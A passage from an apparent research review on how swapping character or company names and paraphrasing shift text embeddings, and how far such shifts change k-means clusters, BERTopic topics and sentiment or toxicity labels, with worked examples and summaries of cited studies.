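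The two pairs are only an illustration, but the main study, which covers 21 collections of sentences, offers some indirect support. Yamauchi and Aizawa added a small trained layer to an otherwise unchanged embedding model and tested whether it could recognise paraphrases. The AUC was 0.885 on pairs of questions from the website Quora, but only 0.699 on PAWS-Wiki, where sentences share most of their words whether or not they mean the same. The model has much more trouble detecting a difference in meaning when vocabulary is little help.

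*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) measured the effect of vocabulary more directly by replacing phrases in English and Portuguese sentences. The cosine between two versions of a sentence correlated moderately to strongly with the share of words they had in common. Longer sentences kept a larger share of their words and so had higher cosines. Length did not reliably reduce the effect of name swaps in plot summaries, probably because longer summaries mention their characters more often.

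### What a topic model predicts for names

A mathematical result suggests that some name swaps should have no effect at all. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, assumes that each document mixes a fixed number of topics and draws its words independently from that mixture. A word's topic loadings are its probabilities under each topic. The theorem concerns word vectors whose dot products match how often words occur together:

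v·u = P(v, u) / (P(v) P(u)) − 1.

The result is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Under this model, words with proportional topic loadings get identical vectors, so a name that is ten times rarer than another under every topic gets the same vector.

If half the documents in a collection are about sport, half are about physics and none are about both, a word's vector reduces to a single number, (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the word's probability in sport and b its probability in physics. A racing driver's name that occurs 9 times per 10,000 words in sport and once in physics gets 0.8. A less famous driver's name that occurs a tenth as often in each also gets 0.8. A physicist's name with the opposite pattern gets −0.8, and "Michael", equally common in both, gets 0.

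Replacing one driver's name with the other's therefore leaves the document's average unchanged, but replacing it with the physicist's name moves the average. If the name makes up 14 per cent of the words, the average moves by 0.14 × 1.6, or 0.224. A name with no link to any topic has a vector of zero however many topics there are, because it occurs with every word exactly as often as it would by chance. Swapping one such name for another, such as James for Michael in a story, would not move the embedding.

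Transformer embeddings don't behave this way. The names Timothy and Luis have no obvious topic, yet exchanging them lowered the cosine similarity to 0.64. Drawing all replacement names from one country should make their associations more alike, but it reduced the shift in the embeddings by less than a fifth.

One reason may be that names break the assumption of independent draws. Once the name Ingrid appears in a novel, it will probably appear on the next page too, whatever the novel is about. The name is strongly linked to that book but not to a broad topic. A model can learn this link in contrastive training whenever two texts about the same book are paired. The theorem also gives no extra weight to rare words, whereas the training explanation does.

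The proof covers fixed word vectors. Freyaldenhoven extends it to Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, but only for the target that Word2Vec's training approximates. With GloVe, a word's overall frequency can also affect its vector. Averaging fixed vectors preserves the topic mixture. Transformer models often average too, but their token vectors depend on context, so the proof doesn't apply to them. It still suggests that swapping names with strong links to different topics should move a transformer's embedding further than swapping names without such links. An experiment could test this by making both kinds of swap in the same texts.

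### Which causes have experiments behind them

The name swaps are interventions, so they establish that names move the vector. Nikolaev and Padó also chose every word of their sentences, and they combined the subjects, verbs and other elements in every possible way so that their regression could separate the effect of each. Their evidence on subjects and verbs is therefore causal for the sentences they used. They suspect that the training data are responsible, because questions and conversations keep returning to the same people and things, but they didn't test this.

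Kurita and colleagues compared networks before and after contrastive training, which comes closer to testing the cause. Their comparison supports the claim that this training can increase the weight of informative words. It doesn't show which feature of the training pairs is responsible, or how much of the movement after a name swap is due to the increase.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained transformers from scratch on artificial English sentences to control what the networks had to learn. In one of the later layers, noun identity accounted for most of the variation between vectors, while whether a noun was singular or plural accounted for less. Features with more possible values generally accounted for more of the variation, which could help explain the influence of names, since they have thousands of possible values.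 But in the final layer of the encoder, the part that most resembles an embedding model, sentence structure dominated.

The effects of tokenisation and context on name swaps are plausible but untested. The training explanation still needs an experiment that trains two copies of one network on the same text pairs, one with the original names and the other with different names in the two texts of each pair. The second copy could not use names to match the texts, so if the explanation is right, a name swap should move its embeddings much less. Tran and Dinh did something similar when they replaced names with placeholders before training, but they measured how well their models matched stories, not how far a name swap moved the embeddings.

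## When an edit changes a document's cluster or topic

The argument's third premise is that the embedding shift changes the output. For k-means with fixed centres, a little algebra shows exactly when it does. Let x be a document's embedding, a the centre of its own cluster, b the centre of another cluster, and δ the shift. After the edit the document lies at x + δ, and it changes cluster if b is now the nearer centre:

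‖x + δ − b‖² < ‖x + δ − a‖².

Multiplying out gives ‖δ‖² on both sides, so that term cancels. What remains is

2δ·(b − a) > ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖².

The left-hand side depends only on the part of the shift that points from a to b, and the right-hand side only on where the document was before the edit. Dividing both sides by twice the distance between the centres turns the right-hand side into the document's margin.

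Suppose a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and x = (0.4, 0). The right-hand side is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, so the document changes cluster if it moves more than 0.10 towards b. A shift of 0.67 at right angles to that direction, as long as the shift from a name swap in a film summary under all-mpnet-base-v2, leaves the document in the same cluster.

But most collections have more than two clusters, so a sideways shift can move a document into a third. If there is another centre at (0.4, 1), the shift of 0.67 can put the document at (0.4, 0.67), which is 0.33 from the new centre and 0.78 from its original one. As the number of clusters grows, there are fewer directions in which a document can shift without changing cluster.

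The direction of a shift can matter more than its length. This example uses made-up margins, spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, and one boundary to cross. If name swaps shift the vectors by 0.67 in random directions among 768 dimensions, the vectors typically move 0.024 along the line to the other centre, and about 3 per cent of documents change cluster. If a fifth of the same shift's length typically lies along that line, about 18 per cent change cluster.

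A name swap can move a document towards another cluster because a cluster's centre is the average of its documents' embeddings. Suppose a third of the summaries in one cluster come from a series about a detective called Ingrid. The centre then lies partly in the direction of that name, so renaming Elena to Ingrid in a romance moves the romance towards the detective stories. If every name is equally common in all clusters, names don't make the centres differ, and the swap doesn't particularly tend to move a document from one cluster to another.

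### When the program clusters the collection again

The condition above assumes fixed centres, but the centres move when someone edits the whole collection and runs k-means again. If the edit shifts every vector by the same δ, every centre can shift by δ too, the distances stay the same, and no document needs to change cluster. Only differences between the documents' shifts can alter the grouping, so a large average shift doesn't imply that many documents will change cluster.

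The effect of names therefore depends on how they are distributed across the collection. Suppose 400 summaries come from two series of books, each with its own cast, and each series is half heists and half romances. Suppose also that the two plots lie 0.4 apart in the embedding space and the two casts 0.6 apart, in directions at right angles. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance from documents to their cluster centres. With two clusters, grouping by plot leaves every document 0.3 from its centre, for a total of 400 × 0.09 = 36. Grouping by series leaves every document 0.2 from its centre, for a total of 400 × 0.04 = 16. Grouping by series is therefore the better k-means solution, so the clusters follow the names rather than the plots.

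Suppose instead that every summary has a different cast, with any two casts still 0.6 apart but each in its own direction. No division into two groups can then bring many similar casts together. The names add about 72 to the total however k-means divides the summaries, and ignoring the plot adds another 16, so k-means groups them by plot. The names still add distance, and in a real model their directions would overlap a little with the direction of the plot. Scattered names therefore blur the clusters and push some documents across a boundary, but they don't create an alternative grouping for k-means to find.

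The clearest examples of names dominating topics come from older topic models that count words and don't use embeddings. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Jockers, who studies literature with such models, ran one on 50 novels and got a topic that was plainly *Moby Dick* and another that was plainly *Dracula*. When he excluded about 5,600 common names and kept the other settings the same, a seafaring topic appeared that was absent from the first run, even though seafaring occurs in both novels. The list of names was incomplete, and Heyward, from *The Last of the Mohicans*, still turned up in another topic.

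In *Authorless Topic Models*, Thompson and Mimno trained LDA on the pages of 1,206 science fiction novels by 245 authors, and on about 52,000 opinions from the supreme courts of the 50 US states. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the topics were closely tied to particular authors or courts. Using more topics did not reduce this share.

One measure is the entropy of a topic's distribution over authors, which is high when many authors contribute evenly. A topic about schools and universities scored 6.79 bits, equivalent to about 110 equal contributors. A topic consisting almost entirely of names and places from Anne McCaffrey's dragon novels scored 0.28 bits, equivalent to 1.2 authors. Another topic looked diverse, at 5.44 bits, but only because it mixed characters from several unrelated authors.

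Thompson and Mimno point out that such a topic is not an error in itself. A topic model groups words that often occur together and hardly anywhere else, as Harry, Ron and Hermione do. The topic is useless only to someone who already knows which books belong to the series and wants to find themes across them. News has a similar problem. Names make up a larger share of the top words in word-count topics than of the words in the articles.

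*Topic Stability over Noisy Sources* (2015) indirectly supports the distinction between scattered and shared changes. The study added artificial transcription errors to several collections and retrained LDA. Deleting up to half the words at random did little harm, but inserting words or replacing them according to their sound made the topics much less stable. The paper's explanation is that random deletion barely changes the overall distribution of words, while the other errors change it systematically.

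These results come from word counts, so they don't establish that a current embedding model would group novels by their characters. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) comes closer by clustering embeddings of political documents from different sources. The clusters matched the documents' policy categories better after a mathematical operation removed information about the source from the vectors. The match improved for every combination of sources, though some multilingual models gained very little. Features shared by documents from the same source can therefore make embeddings cluster less by subject. These features include style, format and names, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

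### How a document can lose its topic

HDBSCAN, the clustering step in BERTopic, has no centres, so the k-means condition doesn't apply to it. It first measures each document's core distance, which is the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour and is large in sparse regions. It then treats the distance between two documents as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. It links the documents into a tree and cuts the longest links first. Groups above a minimum size can become clusters, and documents that break off alone or in small groups become outliers.

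A sideways shift, which may be harmless in k-means, can separate a document from its topic. Suppose a document's fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.3 away and an edit moves the document by 0.4 at right angles to the directions of all its neighbours. That neighbour is now √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 away, so every link from the document to its topic is at least 0.5 long. If links of 0.3 connect the other members, the edited document separates from the topic before they do.

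An edit can also change the topics of unedited documents. If the minimum topic size is ten and a topic has exactly ten documents, losing one dissolves the topic, and the other nine may become outliers. BERTopic also runs UMAP before HDBSCAN. UMAP mainly preserves neighbours, so how far an embedding shifts in the original space doesn't translate directly into distance in the reduced space. A small shift that changes a document's neighbours may affect its topic more than a large shift that doesn't.

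Outliers, the documents assigned to no topic, are common even without edits. *Automated Identification of Competing Narratives in Political Discourse on Social Media* (2026) applied BERTopic to political tweets with a minimum topic size of 500, which left 43 per cent of the tweets without a topic. It used the embedding model paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2. With that model, changing the names in film summaries gave an average cosine similarity of only 0.75 between the original and edited versions. Edits could move many documents in a collection like this into or out of a topic, but nobody has counted how many would move.

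Topic assignments also depend on the model's settings. In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two collections with varying settings. In one series of 301 runs on the larger collection, the number of sentences without a topic ranged from 41,846 to 62,180. Compton warns that even runs with identical settings can give different results, because UMAP involves chance.

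The closest thing to a test of surface edits in BERTopic is a comparison of topics before and after typos were corrected. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026) corrected 1,163 typos in 14,238 answers from US childcare providers about their families' biggest challenges, so most answers stayed the same. The answers averaged 15.6 words, and 7.4 per cent were a single word.

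Of BERTopic's 30 topics, 18 kept all five of their top words, nine kept four, and one kept two. The remaining two topics shared no top words with any counterpart. BERTopic was much steadier than the word-count model in the same study, in which no topic kept more than two of its top five. But this compares only word lists, from one run of each version. A topic can keep its top words while many documents enter or leave it, and the two topics that disappeared might also have disappeared if the researchers had rerun the unedited text with another random seed.

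Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence that documents changed groups. Jiang and colleagues added the same survey question to every answer before embedding it, so that "Income." became an answer to a question about challenges and concerns. This didn't change what anyone had answered, and they left the question out when the program chose the topic words. Average topic coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur together on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.12.

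The program drew the topic words from the same text in both versions, so the change in coherence must come from a different grouping of the answers. Besides including the question, one version also kept the punctuation and common words that were removed from the other before embedding. The regrouping was an improvement, at least by the coherence score, so an edit that preserves meaning can make clusters better as well as worse.

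### Names in topic labels

Names can also change a topic's label without moving any document, because BERTopic chooses the label from word counts. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) found that in judgments of the Italian Supreme Court, the names of people, places and companies became topic keywords, and many topics seemed to be about them instead of the law. After the researchers replaced the names with general placeholders, the placeholders occurred in so many topics that the weighting formula gave them low scores, and they dropped out of the labels.

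The observation does not include a count of affected topics. The replacement changed both the text that BERTopic embedded and the text it took labels from, so some of the difference may come from documents that moved to other topics.

An experimenter could separate the two effects because BERTopic can use differently prepared text for each step, as Grootendorst notes. Removing the names only from the word counts would change the labels but leave every document in the same cluster. Removing them only from the text used for the embeddings would leave the word counts for any fixed group of documents unchanged, so a new label would mean that the group had changed. Without such a check, a user who sees the heroine's name disappear from a label can't tell whether any summaries have changed clusters.

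### Counting the documents that move

The reassignment rate is the share of documents whose cluster changes after an edit. Since cluster numbers are arbitrary, the experimenter first has to match the new clusters to the old ones, usually by pairing those that share the most documents.

The number of documents counted as changing cluster can depend on the rule for matching old clusters to new ones. Suppose a cluster of 40 documents splits into two clusters of 20. If each old cluster can match only one new cluster, 20 documents count as moved, but if it can match several, none do.

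The adjusted Rand index avoids matching by looking at pairs of documents. Let T be the number of all possible pairs, A the number of pairs that share a cluster before the edit, B the number that share one afterwards, and S the number that share one both times. By chance, one would expect S to be about AB/T. The index is

(S − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose 100 documents are in two clusters of 50, and an edit moves five documents in each direction. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of documents, 2,450 share a cluster before the edit, 2,450 share one after it, and 2,000 do both, which gives an index of 0.64. If the 100 documents are instead in ten clusters of ten, and one document moves from each cluster to the next, the reassignment rate is still 10 per cent but the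 index is 0.78. Neither measure can replace the other, so it is best to report both.

A reassignment rate also needs a baseline, because clusters change for reasons unrelated to the edit. In *TRACE*, a study of how research teams should organise work with AI, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) provide unusually detailed figures. They started from 2,258 short descriptions of what software teams do, such as checking colleagues' work before accepting it. They embedded these with bge-base-en-v1.5 and used k-means to form 56 clusters, which a language model sorted into eight broader families.

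To test the result, they reclustered the descriptions, changing one choice at a time. They matched each new cluster to the family that most of its members had belonged to, and counted how many of 2,139 descriptions kept their family.

| What changed | Descriptions that kept their family |
|---|---|
| Only the random starting centres (three runs) | 71.4 to 71.8% |
| 75 clusters instead of 56 | 72.7% |
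| 45 clusters instead of 56 | 70.5% |
| Ward linkage instead of k-means | 68.7% |
| Embedding model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) | 65.7% |
| Average linkage instead of k-means | 55.2% |
| Random allocation to clusters | about 43% |

The chance level is 43 per cent because 43 per cent of the descriptions belong to one family, peer review, and a program that had learned nothing could be right that often by matching every cluster to it.

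Changing the embedding model moved 34 per cent of the descriptions to another family, but rerunning k-means on the same vectors from different random centres moved about 28 per cent. The new model therefore accounts for only about six points more. An experimenter who renamed every character in a collection, clustered it again and found 28 per cent of the documents in new groups could easily blame the new names, even though another run on the original text might have moved just as many.

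K-means gives the same result each time only if the starting centres are fixed as well as the number of clusters, as the first row of the table shows. Compton writes that choosing the number of clusters should be enough.

The clusters changed more than the families did. The adjusted Rand index between the original clusters and the three reruns was only 0.27 to 0.31. A description that moves between two clusters of the same family lowers this index but counts as unmoved in the table. These figures are specific to this collection, where descriptions of teamwork resemble one another and many could reasonably belong to several of the 56 clusters. Clusters should be much more stable in a collection with a few sharply separated subjects, so each experiment needs its own reruns as a baseline.

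### What paraphrasing does to clustering scores

Frank and Afli's two benchmarks, PTEB and HTEB, score clustering by the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 100. The score is high when each cluster contains documents from only one category and each category stays together in one cluster.

In PTEB, Frank and Afli paraphrased texts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups.

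| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 32.99 | 34.51 | +1.52 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 51.25 | 48.52 | −2.73 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 50.18 | 47.44 | −2.74 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 55.51 | 50.03 | −5.48 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 45.61 | 39.57 | −6.04 |

The average change was −3.09 points. For each model, the scores of six sets of paraphrases had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0, so the larger losses well exceed the variation between runs. On MasakhaNEWS, a collection of news in African languages, the average loss was only 1.26 points and the variation between runs was as high as 2.3, which is too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

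HTEB adds seven kinds of edit. Scores fell on all three English clustering collections for all 11 models that Frank and Afli tested on English data. Two of the collections consist of biology and medicine preprints.

| Collection | Average change | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | −10.2 | 3.6 (Jina) | 14.4 (Jasper) |
| bioRxiv | −7.6 | 2.1 (Llama-Nemotron) | 14.7 (F2LLM) |
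| medRxiv | −4.4 | 1.5 (Llama-Nemotron) | 7.7 (F2LLM) |

Translation makes up a third of each HTEB score, so these losses overstate the effect of rewording within English. On 20 Newsgroups, all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 12.8 points in HTEB but 2.7 in PTEB, which uses only paraphrases. Still, the differences between models are large enough to affect which one to choose. Frank and Afli found that Jasper scored higher than Jina on the original posts (59.28 to 54.20) but lower after the edits (44.89 to 50.65).

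Neither benchmark shows what percentage of documents change cluster after paraphrasing. A three-point drop in V-measure doesn't correspond to a fixed number of documents, and the score can stay the same even when many documents move. If 70 of 100 documents are in the right cluster both before and after an edit, they may be the same 70, or 30 may have gone from right to wrong and another 30 from wrong to right. In the second case, 60 documents have changed cluster and the score is the same. Similarly, EmbeddingGemma scored higher after paraphrasing, but many documents may still have left the correct cluster while others joined it.

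Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite's study contains a real example of this, although it didn't involve edits. Two language models separately sorted the 56 clusters into families, and the researchers arranged each set of families under the same five principles. Each principle's share of the descriptions differed by at most 5.2 percentage points between the two arrangements, but only 61 per cent of the descriptions that had a principle in the first arrangement kept it in the second. One principle held 9.1 per cent of the descriptions in the first and 10.9 per cent in the second, yet only 32 per cent of its original members remained. Comparing only the group sizes would have made the result look much more stable than it was.

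Researchers often report topic sizes as findings, for instance that 12 per cent of complaints concern delivery. Such a figure may change little when documents are edited if about as many enter the topic as leave it. But a reader can't assume that any particular complaint will stay in the same topic.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test that swaps the names in a collection of documents, clusters the embeddings again and counts the documents that changed cluster. Manchanda and Shivaswamy raised the possibility that documents would change cluster, but measured only the similarity of pairs of texts. Several related studies don't answer the question either.

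*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) clusters embeddings of passages from companies' earnings calls, then swaps names between passages in the same cluster to hide which company is speaking. Embedding the altered passages would show whether they still fall into the same clusters.

*Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) uses trained classifiers instead of clusters, and counts how often the topic predicted for a sentence differs from the one predicted for its simplified version. Replacing every name with the word "NAME" in both versions made the predictions differ more often, probably because the sentences became more ambiguous. This suggests that names are not only a source of instability, since a name that stays the same may keep a text in its topic when the rest of the wording changes.

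Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite's data would also allow a direct test of whether paraphrasing changes a description's cluster. Two language models independently restated about a tenth of the descriptions, and the average cosine between the two wordings was 0.84, compared with 0.55 for different descriptions. That is a relative shift of 0.16 / 0.45, or 0.36, which is larger than the 0.23 for name swaps in film summaries under all-mpnet-base-v2. Part of the shift may reflect real differences in meaning between the two restatements. Assigning the second wordings to the existing 56 cluster centres would show how many descriptions change cluster.

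A proper test of how names affect clustering would need two parts. The first would keep the cluster centres fixed, rename the characters in one document at a time, and record the document's margin and whether it changed cluster. The second would rename the characters throughout the collection and cluster it again. Clustering the unedited text repeatedly would give a baseline, and replacing an equal number of ordinary words would show whether names have a special effect.

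The second part should also compare choosing fresh names for every document with using one list of replacements for the whole collection, so that every Elena becomes an Ingrid. Fresh names should break up clusters that had formed around a series, because its documents would no longer share character names. With a single list, they would still share names, so the clusters should mostly survive.

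## When an edit changes a sentiment label or another classification

Manchanda and Shivaswamy suggested that new names could change a text's sentiment label as well as its cluster. The geometry is almost the same in both cases. A linear classifier gives a text a positive label if its score, s = w·x + b, is above zero, and an embedding shift δ changes that score by w·δ. A text with a positive label therefore turns negative only if

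w·δ < −s,

and a text with a negative label turns positive only if w·δ > −s. Dividing the size of s by the length of w gives the text's margin. The cluster centres in k-means come from the texts alone, whereas w comes from examples with correct labels.

Let w have length 1. As in the k-means example, a shift of 0.67 in a random direction typically moves the text by only 0.024 along w. A text with a margin of 0.05 would usually keep its label, even though the cosine between its old and new embeddings falls to 0.78. An edit that moves the same text by only 0.10, but straight towards the boundary, flips the label and leaves the cosine at 0.995.

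With margins spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, the random shifts flip about 3 per cent of the labels, the same share as for clusters. If the smaller edit moves every text by 0.10 towards the negative side, it flips a third of the positive texts and none of the negative ones. Ranking the two edits by cosine would therefore give the wrong order for how many labels they flip.

Name swaps could have either effect. If the new names come at random from a long list, they may move different texts in different directions, and the flips to positive and to negative would roughly balance. If all the new names come from one country or one gender, they may move every text the same way, and the classifier would then consistently rate one group of people lower.

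### What a classifier can learn from labels

Logistic regression finds w through many small corrections. For each training text, it adds a small multiple of

(y − p) x

to w, where y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and p is the current predicted probability that the text is positive. Positive texts pull w towards their embeddings and negative texts push it away. If Elena appears equally often in praise and in complaints, the pulls and pushes along the direction of her name roughly cancel, and w ends up with little weight there. K-means has no y. It adds up squared distances in all directions, so a difference in names counts as much as an equally large difference in plot.

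The cancelling works only with enough examples. Frank and Afli note that the standard benchmark for embeddings now trains its classifiers on eight examples per label, although they used the full training sets. With two labels, that makes 16 texts. If three of them mention Elena, there is a one-in-five chance that all three have the same label, and the classifier may then give weight to her name.

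A name can also predict the label across a whole training set. Suppose two actors, Adams and Brook, appear in equally many film reviews, and 70 per cent of the Adams reviews are positive but only 30 per cent of the Brook reviews. Suppose also that the names are otherwise unrelated to the wording. The most accurate classifier then adds log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, to the score for Adams and subtracts 0.85 for Brook.

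If the other words of a review alone give it a 60 per cent chance of being positive, the chance rises to 78 per cent with Adams in it and falls to 39 per cent with Brook. Swapping one name for the other therefore flips the label, as it does for every review whose other words give a chance between 30 and 70 per cent. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, because using the names makes the classifier more accurate as long as new reviews follow the same pattern.

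Real classifiers pick up shortcuts of this kind. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) trained BERT to classify IMDB film reviews and estimated which words most influenced each label. At least 12 per cent of the reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10". In one group of reviews that the classifier labelled negative, almost all the most influential words were numbers, and 98 per cent of the reviews in that group contained a rating.

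A rating is at least fair evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but in another experiment Ebert and colleagues added training sentences whose labels depended on a pair of made-up words alone. The trained classifier labelled every such sentence according to those words. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect toxic (abusive or offensive) comments, and it marked "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic. When they inserted one of the ten most influential words into harmless comments, the predicted probability of toxicity rose by 0.41 on average. Words for social groups, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing such errors, raised it by only 0.06.

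None of these words was a personal name, but a made-up word is a close substitute, since it has no meaning apart from the labels it appears with. The training also changed the whole BERT network, whereas a classifier trained on frozen embeddings can use a name only to the extent that the embedding encodes it. Embeddings do preserve traces of names, so such a classifier could learn the same shortcut, though perhaps in a weaker form.

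### Four different measurements

Studies of names and classifiers measure different things, which are easy to confuse. Some measure changes in the classifier's score, which may not change the label. Others count label flips, whether or not the new label is correct. Others measure accuracy, which falls only if more labels go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Still others compare errors across groups of names.

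Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews, 50 of which are positive. When the reviews contain the name Elena, it mistakes ten positive reviews for negative ones. When Ingrid replaces Elena, it mistakes ten negative reviews for positive ones instead. Its accuracy is 90 per cent with either name, but 20 reviews change label, and all 20 are labelled negative with Elena and positive with Ingrid.

### Names in online comments

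Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, gave an early demonstration that names affect sentiment and toxicity scores. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time, and recorded the scores from a sentiment system (−1 to 1) and a toxicity system (0 to 1).

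For each comment, the range is the gap between its highest and lowest score across all names. The table gives the average range and the average standard deviation.

| Source of comments | Sentiment: range | Sentiment: standard deviation | Toxicity: range | Toxicity: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians' posts | 0.360 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.022 |
| Facebook, public figures' posts | 0.420 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.025 |
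| Reddit | 0.376 | 0.072 | 0.107 | 0.022 |
| Fitocracy, a fitness forum | 0.364 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.022 |

Each range depends on the two most extreme names for that comment, so the standard deviations, which are about a fifth as large, describe a typical name better. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment system is much more sensitive than the toxicity system, but part of that difference arises because the sentiment scale is twice as long. The sentiment range is three and a half times the toxicity range in raw scores, but less than twice as large as a share of the scale.

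A name's effect in one system is also a poor predictor of its effect in the other. "I hate Justin Timberlake" got a higher toxicity score than "I hate Rihanna" (0.90 versus 0.69), but the sentence about Rihanna got a more negative sentiment score (−0.60 versus −0.30).

The researchers also compared which comments were labelled toxic with the original pronoun and which were labelled toxic with a name in its place. Of the comments labelled toxic in at least one version, they measured the share that were labelled toxic in only one. This share was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score required for a toxic label. They take this to mean, roughly, that 10 to 40 per cent of the comments labelled toxic could change label.

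That reading slightly overstates the effect, and the share of all comments that change label can be far smaller. If 50 of 1,000 comments are labelled toxic before the change, 50 after it and 40 both times, the measure is 1 − 40/60, or 0.33. But only 10 of the original 50 (20%) lose the label, and only 20 of the 1,000 comments (2%) change label.

Some of the changes may also be correct. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores, and they chose names with strong associations. The paper describes the two systems only as neural networks and doesn't say whether either was a frozen-embedding classifier. The results therefore show that names can influence sentiment scores, but not that a shift in a sentence embedding was the cause.

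### Politicians and their invented doubles

A more recent experiment separates what a system has learned about a person from the effect of the name itself. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. They asked seven language models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person named. They did this in six languages and collected nearly 25 million answers.

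They chose sentences that would still make sense and be grammatical with a new name, and wrote a male and a female version of each. For example, the right answer for "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" shouldn't depend on who X is.

They measured inconsistency by calculating the entropy of each sentence's labels across all the names, then averaging over the sentences. Entropy is 0 if every name gets the same label, and 0.47 bits if 90 per cent of the names get "positive" and 10 per cent get "neutral". The average was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language. The models tended to give more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre, and more negative labels to those of the right and far right. Differences in wording can't explain this, because every politician appeared in the same sentences.

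Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician's name with an invented one that fitted the same gender, birth year and country. The labels became more consistent and slightly more accurate in most cases, and the political differences largely disappeared. The invented names should vary in spelling about as much as the real ones, so most of the political effect must come from what the models had learned about the people. Smaller differences remained, with women's names getting slightly more positive labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names getting less positive ones.

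This is reassuring for fiction, where a name usually doesn't refer to a real person. Changing Elena to Ingrid should affect a sentiment label less than changing Biden to Trump. But the seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered a written question and were not classifiers trained on embeddings.

*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) tests existing tweet classifiers by replacing each person's name with a common name from a chosen country while keeping the gender the same. It measures how much the number of tweets with each label and the predicted sentiment probabilities change. Keeping the gender the same avoids the mismatched pronouns that probably added to the movement in the film summaries.

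### Companies in financial news

Traders and researchers use sentiment scores to sort financial news, so it matters whether a company's name affects the score. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) traces this concern to a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin, who found that company names and general knowledge about the companies can interfere with sentiment predictions.

*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) measured how including a company's name changes sentiment ratings of Japanese earnings reports. Seven language models rated each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the question and once without it. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

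| Model | Rating changed | Higher with the name | Lower with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.6% | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.3% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.5% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Nearly all the changes were by a single point. Qwen2-7B looks the most stable, but it gave usable pairs of ratings for fewer than a fifth of the passages. The results only partly support Nakagawa and colleagues' conclusion that better models are less affected, since Gemini 1.5 Flash changed fewer ratings than the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro.

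Naming the company usually raised GPT-4o's rating and usually lowered Claude 3 Haiku's, although both models rated essentially the same reports. They can't both be responding correctly to facts about the companies.

The experiment adds a company name rather than swapping one for another, so it can't show how much the rating depends on which company is named. The passages may also identify the company when the question doesn't, as in the paper's Nissan example, which mentions "the Nissan Group". The study also doesn't report how often a model changes its rating when asked the same question twice, and that variation could account for some of the changes.

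A changed rating may even be an improvement, depending on the task. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a firm that lays off 10,000 employees. At a struggling retailer, the layoffs are another bad sign, but at a profitable technology company they may indicate cost discipline. The researchers had a language model read transcripts of companies' investor calls and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. Its estimates predicted downgrades better when names and figures were visible than when placeholders hid them. The transcripts were more recent than the model's training data, so the model could not have remembered what happened.

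Someone who forecasts downgrades therefore can't treat changing the company name as a meaning-preserving edit. Treating it that way is more reasonable when the task is only to decide whether a sentence reports good or bad news.

In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) changed words for gender, race or nationality, and physical traits in 16,969 texts from financial news and reports. For instance, they changed "he" to "she" and "American" to "Chinese". They then counted how often the predicted sentiment changed.

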